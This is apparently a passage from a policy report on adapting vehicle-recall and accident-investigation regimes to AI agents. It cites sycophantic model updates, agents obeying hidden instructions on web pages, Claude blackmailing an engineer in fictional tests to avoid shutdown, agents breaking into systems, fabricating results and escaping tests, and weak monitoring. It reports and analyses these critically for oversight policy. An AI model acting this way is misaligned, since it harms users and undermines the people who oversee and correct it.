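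Rollback works well when an update introduces a defect, but not when every earlier version has the same weakness. OpenAI could make GPT-4o less flattering by restoring an earlier version, but developers cannot fix a model's vulnerability to hidden instructions this way because no earlier model was immune to them.

Even on hosted models, a repair may not reach everyone at once. Developers commonly let business customers stay on one version of a model so that the customers' products don't change without warning. Those customers keep the fault until they switch or the developer shuts the version down. A forced switch can break a product that the customer tested only with the old version.

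A model with openly released weights is much harder to recall, because anyone who has downloaded it has a working copy. The developer can delete the original file and publish a corrected one, but it can't remove the copies or make people replace them. Some people will also have trained and shared modified versions. Discussing the GPT-4o rollback, Paul Roetzer of the Marketing AI Institute observed that nobody could have rolled back an open-source model in the same way.

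Like carmakers, developers of open models can't force people to return a faulty product. Registration records help carmakers find owners, but open models have no equivalent register. A regulator could still ask cloud companies to stop hosting the faulty version and ask tool providers to restrict what agents can do. This would protect many users, though not from someone who deliberately keeps running the faulty version.

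### The GPT-4o withdrawal

OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update in April 2025 is a useful precedent because the company found a behavioural fault, removed it and published an explanation within nine days of starting the release. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the release began on 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that it had also supported delusions.

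By Sunday, user feedback and internal monitoring had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the problem and started a full rollback on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable. Free users got the old version back before paying users, according to posts by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, cited in Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*.

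The suspected cause was in training. OpenAI trains its models partly with reward signals, scores that make highly rated replies more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

OpenAI had also missed warnings. The update did well on its standard tests and users in a small trial liked it, but no test before release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the trial results, and later called that decision wrong.

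OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, promised better training and more safeguards. Simon Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, found it "relatively thin" but compared the second, fuller explanation to a good post-mortem on a service outage. OpenAI published the second on Friday 2 May, five working days after it recognised the problem on a Sunday. A carmaker also has five working days to report a safety defect.

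A mandatory filing would still have added facts. OpenAI did not say how many people had used the faulty version, how often its replies were sycophantic before and after the rollback, or whether anyone had come to harm. Quarterly reports could have shown whether the promised tests were in use and what they found. A carmaker would also have had to notify owners directly. Someone whom ChatGPT encouraged on 26 April to quit a job had good reason to learn that the advice came from a version OpenAI had withdrawn, and might not have read the company's blog.

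Requiring the account could also have made it less candid. Its most useful admission was that OpenAI had gone ahead despite its testers' doubts, and a lawyer preparing a filing for a regulator might have advised leaving that out. Requiring a chronology of who raised concerns and when would reduce this risk.

### Models withdrawn or held back in 2026

The nearest thing to a government-ordered recall came on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), the government had learned that Amazon researchers could get around Fable 5's safeguards and use the model to find and exploit security flaws.

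Anthropic disputed the danger, saying that the government's letter gave no details and that the demonstration Anthropic reviewed had found only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. It also said other public models could find them without any bypass, which is an appeal to the standard of comparable products. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported that Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July after the government lifted the controls. *Anthropic to restore access to Fable 5 AI model* (RANE, 2026) adds that Fable 5 would now pass some routine tasks, including coding and debugging, to an older model, Opus 4.8.

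The episode shows how quickly a company can withdraw a hosted model, but customers who had never used the disputed capability also lost access. Anthropic had no published defect finding to respond to and no stated test to pass, whereas a carmaker can argue its case before NHTSA orders a recall. But NHTSA's process would be far too slow in an emergency, so an AI regulator would need a temporary power to restrict a model and a duty to justify the restriction soon afterwards.

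Companies have also stopped models before release. OpenAI cancelled the planned October debut of GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" (quoted in CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, 2026). The model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and worse about pushing ahead with tasks without asking permission, according to *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026). On 30 September Google withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the general public for the time being (Digital Journal, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, 2026).

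These decisions kept faulty products from reaching the public, which a recall can't do. But they depended on each company's own tests and its willingness to delay a launch. OpenAI's comparison with the previous model is a sensible minimum, though a model can improve on its predecessor and still be unsafe.

### Whether a behavioural fix holds

To fix the hotel-page leak, the developer might retrain its model on examples of agents ignoring hidden instructions. The retrained agent could pass a test with the original page and still obey hidden instructions that are worded differently.

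Anthropic's researchers encountered this problem when they tried to stop Claude from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, such as one in which it could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting very similar temptations reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the example replies also explained the ethical reasons for resisting, and to about 1% with a larger set of such examples.

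Training on situations close to the test did not improve the model's results in separate, broader audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had received this kind of training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model with different safety training.

Training text that was less like the test worked better. The researchers trained the model to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas of their own, which matched the best result with 3 million tokens of text instead of about 85 million. The model also did better in a broader audit. The quality of the advice was crucial. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote its answers to fit its constitution, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

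Passing the test that exposed a defect is therefore weak evidence that a recall has repaired it. If the developer has trained the agent on that test, the regulator may even have lost its best way to detect the fault. Waymo's narrow school-bus recall had a similar weakness.

There is also evidence that fixes can carry over to other settings and models. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods to mitigate ten known failures, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. However, public benchmarks already measured these failures, and a newly discovered defect may have no benchmark.

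A regulator should not assume that a repair that works on one developer's model will work across the industry. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) tried to reproduce an OpenAI result in which training on traits such as truthfulness improved behaviour more broadly. They succeeded with one open model, GPT-OSS-20B, but got much weaker results with others. They suspect that their training data was not good enough for the newer models, which also had less room to improve.

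In Lindsey (2026), *Interpretability team priorities update*, the head of an Anthropic research team writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. After Anthropic had reported progress on blackmail, Lynch and colleagues tested newer models and found other failures, such as helping a user conceal fraud. They were looking for failures in simulations, so their results don't show how common these are in real use.

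A regulator could keep a set of test situations that the developer has never seen, with different websites, tools and wording. By the 3/*n* rule, no leaks on 300 new malicious pages would suggest a failure rate below about 1% for pages of that kind. That estimate assumes the pages are chosen at random, but real attackers keep trying until something works, so the regulator would also need testers who try to defeat the repair.

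### Proposals for recall powers

No American agency has a general power to recall AI agents. A bill that Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July 2026 would create part of that power. It would require developers of the most powerful models to keep the technical ability to shut those models down, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems* (2026). In certain emergencies, including a loss of control, the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down or limit a model. The department's cybersecurity agency would write the rules on which companies, models and incidents the law covers.

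Under the bill, a company without a working shutdown mechanism could owe up to $2 million a day, and one that defied an order could owe up to $20 million a day. At the higher rate, the total would exceed NHTSA's maximum penalty for a related series of violations in about a week. But the bill, as Roll Call describes it, is mainly meant for emergency shutdowns. It would do little about a fault that leaks a few hundred people's emails every week, which is closer to what car recalls handle.

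In *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market*, the AI researcher and critic Marcus (2026) argues that companies should withdraw these agents until they can fix them, "just like a car with defective brakes". He bases this on repeated incidents at more than one company, which do suggest a shared weakness. But a brake recall covers the cars with the faulty brakes, while his would cover a whole class of products, including agents whose permissions are too limited for them to do much harm. A narrower recall would suspend particular abilities, such as sending data to new addresses, until the developer had shown that its safeguards worked.

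*From bans to recalls* (Bernstein, 2026) applies the idea to AI companion bots within a public health framework, with particular concern for children.

The European Union's AI Act provides for recalls, which it defines broadly enough to include disabling a system that deployers already have. Article 20 requires the provider of a high-risk system that breaks the rules to correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, but the EU has postponed this duty, along with others. Article 79 lets national authorities order corrective action when a system presents a risk and does not comply with the Act.

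Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission ask providers of general-purpose models to take safety measures after an evaluation raises serious concern about a systemic risk. The Commission can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine a provider that does not comply. This is the closest existing equivalent to NHTSA's recall power, but it applies to the model. If a leak results from a deployer's careless permissions, the model's provider may be the wrong company for the Commission to act against.

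Some American politicians prefer to rely on liability. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have proposed making developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). The Trump administration has also embraced liability as a way to enforce AI safety. In *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, Eastland (2026) expects this to lead to disputes over who pays. Liability gives companies a reason to prevent harm and can compensate victims, but it does not ensure that anyone repairs the other agents with the same fault. It would therefore work better alongside a recall power than in place of one.

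### Objections to the product-defect approach

One objection is that a general-purpose model is too flexible to have a defect, because the same tendency to follow text in a document may be dangerous on a hotel website and essential when a user asks the agent to carry out the steps in a manual. This is a good reason not to recall a model for every bad outcome, but a weaker reason not to recall a configuration, since a regulator can require approval for outgoing messages without deciding how the model should treat all text.

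Under car law, the government can prove a defect from failures in normal operation without showing what caused them. The same approach could answer critics who say that nobody can locate the defect in an AI agent. Even OpenAI offered only an early assessment of why GPT-4o had become sycophantic. Verifying a repair is harder than proving a defect when neither the company nor the regulator understands the cause, so tests on unseen situations are especially important.

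A third worry is that formal recalls would slow repairs. An engineer who has to consult a lawyer before changing a system prompt may leave a dangerous prompt in place overnight. The law could avoid this by letting companies repair first and file later, as Waymo did. Developers, like makers of automated cars, might still be tempted to present a safety repair as a routine update.

Finally, a government could use a recall power to punish a company it disliked or to favour a competitor. This risk exists even without a recall law, as the Fable 5 order shows, because officials can already use powers written for other purposes. A statute could require officials to name the defect, disclose their evidence to the company and accept court review. Those safeguards would be weakest in an emergency, when officials act first and much of the evidence may be secret.

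## Who investigates, and with what independence and staff

NHTSA and the NTSB can investigate the same crash, and both can compel evidence, but only NHTSA can fine companies and order recalls. The NTSB is limited to publishing its view of the cause and recommending changes. Congress took the NTSB out of the Department of Transportation in the 1970s so that it could criticise the department's agencies.

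| | NHTSA's defects office | NTSB |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Do these vehicles have a safety defect? | What caused this accident, and what would prevent another? |
| Means of getting evidence | Information requests backed by daily fines | Subpoenas, and first access to wreckage and data |
| Who decides | The head of NHTSA | Five board members, by vote |
| Result | A recall, or a closed case | A probable cause and recommendations |
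| Company's part | Answers questions and can contest the finding | Lends engineers to help establish the facts |
| Staff | More than 90 in 2020 | About 400, for all kinds of transport |

### How the NTSB uses company engineers

The NTSB investigates about 2,500 accidents a year, most of them in aviation, according to NTSB's *The Party System*. With 400 employees, it has about seven weeks of one person's time for each. The board therefore asks companies and agencies involved in an accident to become "parties" to the investigation and lend it specialists. A robotaxi company can send an engineer who can read its logs, but not a lawyer.

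The Code of Federal Regulations (2022) limits the influence a company has as a party to an investigation. Its engineers take instructions from the board's investigators, and the board can expel a party that withholds information. If the company reviews its own procedures because of the accident, it must give the board the findings. Parties check the factual reports for accuracy but take no part in the analysis. They can propose their own findings of cause, which the board puts on the public record.

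In April 2018 the NTSB removed Tesla as a party to its investigation of a fatal Autopilot crash in Mountain View, California, because the company had released information about the crash too early. Tesla said it had chosen to leave. A company removed as a party still has to obey the board's subpoenas, and the board alone decides when and how to test the evidence.

The NTSB also has more freedom than NHTSA to publish what it learns. It may disclose confidential business information when necessary to support a key finding, a recommendation or its statement of probable cause. The company gets at least ten days' notice and a chance to comment.

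Under the party system, the board still depends on people who know which records exist. A company engineer reading a draft factual report may correct an error that hurts the company but stay quiet about an omission that helps it. This is less of a problem when parties with opposing interests read the same draft, as an airline and an aircraft maker might.

The board does not investigate to assign blame or liability, and under the U.S. Code, reports containing its conclusions cannot be used as evidence in lawsuits for damages. Lawyers can still use the staff's factual reports, so an engineer who admits to investigators that her team knew about a fault may still hurt her employer in court.

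### Recommendations without the power to enforce them

The president nominates the NTSB's five board members, and the Senate confirms them for five-year terms (NTSB, 2024). The board has used its independence to criticise regulators. In two recent examples from Aerocorner's *What Is the NTSB?*, it blamed the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) placement of a helicopter route for a mid-air collision over the Potomac, and listed the FAA's weak enforcement as a contributing factor when a door plug came off an Alaska Airlines jet. The FAA would have had little credibility investigating its own role in either accident.

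However, fixed terms offer less protection than they appear to. In May 2025 the White House dismissed the board's vice chair, Alvin Brown, before his term ended.

Airlines and manufacturers typically adopt the board's recommendations, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps*. NHTSA has been less receptive on automation. Koopman lists six recommendations from 2015 to 2019 for which the board rated NHTSA's or its parent department's response unacceptable, and says NHTSA accepted a few others. He gives no total, and his list dates from 2021, so it can't be used to calculate a current acceptance rate.

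One of the six recommendations, from 2017, asked NHTSA to find a way to verify that carmakers restrict Level 2 systems to the conditions they were designed for. The Key Largo crash happened two years later, and the plaintiffs blamed Tesla for allowing Autopilot on unsuitable roads. Nobody can know whether the recommended check would have prevented the crash, but the board had identified the weakness and had no way to get it fixed.

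### NHTSA's staff and its exposure to politics

In 2020 NHTSA's defects office had more than 90 employees in nine divisions, according to the agency. Five divisions investigated vehicles, and the other four handled recalls, correspondence, trend analysis and support. None specialised in automated driving. The office divides complaints by manufacturer, so the same division reads complaints about a company's brakes and its driving software.

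In 2019 the office received about 75,000 complaints and more than 125,000 reports and service bulletins from manufacturers. That is roughly nine documents per working day for each employee, including support staff, in addition to the work of investigating. This workload helps explain why the office misses its deadlines.

Those staff numbers predate the federal job cuts of 2025, which also affected NHTSA. The cuts raised a conflict of interest, because Elon Musk helped lead the government's cost-cutting while NHTSA was investigating Tesla. The office still seems to be pursuing the company. Since August 2025 it has opened the audit of Tesla's late crash reports and the traffic-violation case, and has upgraded the visibility case. But a smaller office can still favour a company unintentionally by taking longer over every case.

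NHTSA generally answers doubts about its objectivity by saying that outside experts have vetted its procedures and that it runs regular quality checks. Those safeguards help with ranking complaints, but they do less to protect the office's budget or the final decision on a recall, which a political appointee makes.

### Who can investigate an AI incident now

No American body has the job of explaining AI incidents, though several can examine parts of one.

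| Investigator | Power to obtain logs | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Has its own logs, but must ask other companies for theirs | Whatever it chooses |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Receives reports, but SB 53 gives it no power to demand the logs behind them | Anonymised yearly totals from 2027 |
| State attorneys general | Can issue subpoenas when they investigate possible violations | Mainly lawsuits and settlements |
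| EU AI Office | Can demand information and evaluate models, with fines for refusal | Has no duty to publish incident findings |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Can compel documents and testimony | Mainly complaints and settlements |
| Outside auditor | Whatever the company agrees to | Whatever the company agrees to |

The FTC has the strongest compulsory powers of the American federal bodies now looking at these companies. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News. Axios later reported that it had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. But the FTC is looking for unfair or deceptive treatment of consumers, which doesn't easily describe an incident like the Hugging Face breach, where the victim was another company and the agents were not serving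 a customer.

Developers know the most about their own systems but also have the most to lose from an unfavourable finding. After Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests, Anthropic told Congress in a letter that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and were not evidence of misaligned goals. This was the narrower and more convenient explanation, and the company later retreated from it. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts that the policy advocate Nathan Calvin included the letter in a list of criticisms of the company, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded that the company could have handled it better.

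OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the company brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to help validate key findings about the breach, and METR and Redwood Research to study the models' behavior. The outside review put the number of attacking agents at about 700, replacing an earlier belief that there had been only one or two, according to Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Wijk and colleagues write that OpenAI's own understanding was still changing while they worked, so the higher number doesn't mean that OpenAI had hidden the other agents.

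Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, Reuters reported in December. The agreement implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors before they know the standards. An audit also differs from an accident investigation, because an auditor may confirm that a company followed its procedures without asking why a particular agent deleted a database.

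### What METR could and could not tell the public

METR's 2026 projects give some idea of what to expect from outside reviewers. METR took no payment for the first and third, though both companies let it use their models for free.

| | Hugging Face breach (August) | Anthropic's risk report (October) | Speed of Anthropic's research (November) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What METR saw | About 1,300 transcripts, over six days at OpenAI | The internal version of the report | Internal data and about 15 interviews, over eleven weeks |
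| Company's control over the text | Could redact non-public information | Could veto or redact | Could redact non-public information |
| What the company removed | Little of importance, by METR's account | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

The October review concerned Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, tentatively agreed, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

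Anthropic had left some examples out of the public version of its report, and those examples led the reviewers to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers still can't see the examples or judge how much weaker the monitoring was, but they now know the public version is too flattering on this point. A reviewer can usefully report this much without disclosing anything confidential.

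The review's main weakness is that it relied entirely on Anthropic's own account, as if NHTSA had read Tesla's answers to an information request but never seen the logs. If Anthropic had overlooked an incident or described it wrongly, the reviewers would have been unlikely to notice.

METR had much better access for its November work. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

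METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) makes its conclusions public but discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the most informative evidence. It includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. That is a serious reason, but the redactions are also a serious loss, because much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations and another expert might have read it differently.

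Ajeya Cotra, one of the three Hugging Face investigators, had argued against this kind of result six weeks earlier. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) wants outside investigators to publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that readers have to trust their honesty but not their judgement. If reviewers publish only a verdict, she argues, nobody can tell a rigorous reviewer from one who is too friendly with the company. Publishing the evidence also lets rival developers copy what works.

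On 15 October, three weeks before METR published its November findings, Anthropic announced looser terms. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a METR team was starting to get access similar to an employee's. The company gave up its veto and limited redactions to narrow categories, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. The November assessment was still published under a broader rule that let Anthropic redact any non-public information.

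Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too small and too close to the industry, and because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it grants. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with such ties might have to decline an audit.

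The October review is some evidence against the charge of closeness, since few companies would welcome its findings, but it doesn't address the concern that access can be revoked. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that this problem affected their work on the Hugging Face breach. They knew their report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, and this influenced how they drafted and redacted it, although they stand by their conclusions. Investigators with the power to compel access would not depend on such invitations.

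### A board, a regulator or the existing agencies

METR has counted 44 cases in which leading companies' agents defied their users' wishes, escaped from a test or fabricated results. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to track such incidents and have independent researchers lead or review in-depth investigations of the worst ones. An AI accident board would go further by giving those researchers legal powers like the NTSB's.

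In 2022 the US Department of Homeland Security set up a similar body for cyberattacks, the Cyber Safety Review Board, modelled partly on the NTSB. The board showed that it could criticise a powerful company in 2024, when it called Microsoft's security culture inadequate in a report on a Chinese break-in to the company's email service. But it had no subpoena power or statutory protection, and in January 2025 the department dismissed all its members while they were studying Chinese hacking of American telephone companies. An AI board would need subpoena power and protection in law.

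An investigation board would not need many people. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic came to about 27 weeks of one person's work, and giving all 44 incidents that much attention would take about 26 people a full year. Finding qualified investigators would be harder, because most people who can interpret a frontier model's training records work for the companies or know people who do. The party system could help. For the PocketOS deletion, a board could have asked all four companies involved for engineers, and each company would have had a reason to challenge the others' accounts.

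The NTSB's biggest weakness as a template is that it is slow. Koopman expects its final report on Waymo and school buses to take 12 to 24 months, whereas METR and Redwood published their findings on the Hugging Face breach about six weeks after the attack. Developers could replace an AI model several times before a board that slow finished its report. The NTSB usually issues a preliminary report within about 30 days, which is a better target for an AI board, provided that companies must preserve the models and logs from the first day.

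A regulator with powers like NHTSA's could act on its findings faster because it could order the repair itself. Companies would probably be less candid with it, since any admission could lead to a fine. It would also sometimes have to judge its own work, for example when an agent failed again after the regulator had accepted a fix. NHTSA reexamines accepted fixes through recall queries, as it has with Tesla and Waymo, so a regulator can manage this conflict. But it would be a poor judge of whether its rules had contributed to an incident.

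Sector agencies already understand the work agents do. A bank regulator can tell whether a payment needed a second approval, and a medical regulator can tell whether a dose was dangerous. But they have less reason to employ people who can interpret a model's reasoning text, and each would see only its own part of a fault that appeared in several industries. Some incidents would fall under no obvious agency, since no sector regulator was responsible for a database like PocketOS's.

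The strongest case is therefore for a board that investigates only a few severe or puzzling incidents each year, including ones in which a regulator's decisions may have played a part, and publishes its evidence. Routine failures would stay with the agencies that already supervise the work, and a regulator would still have to order repairs. The law should require that regulator to respond publicly to the board's recommendations by a deadline. Otherwise the board could spend years identifying weaknesses that nobody fixes, as the NTSB has with driver assistance.
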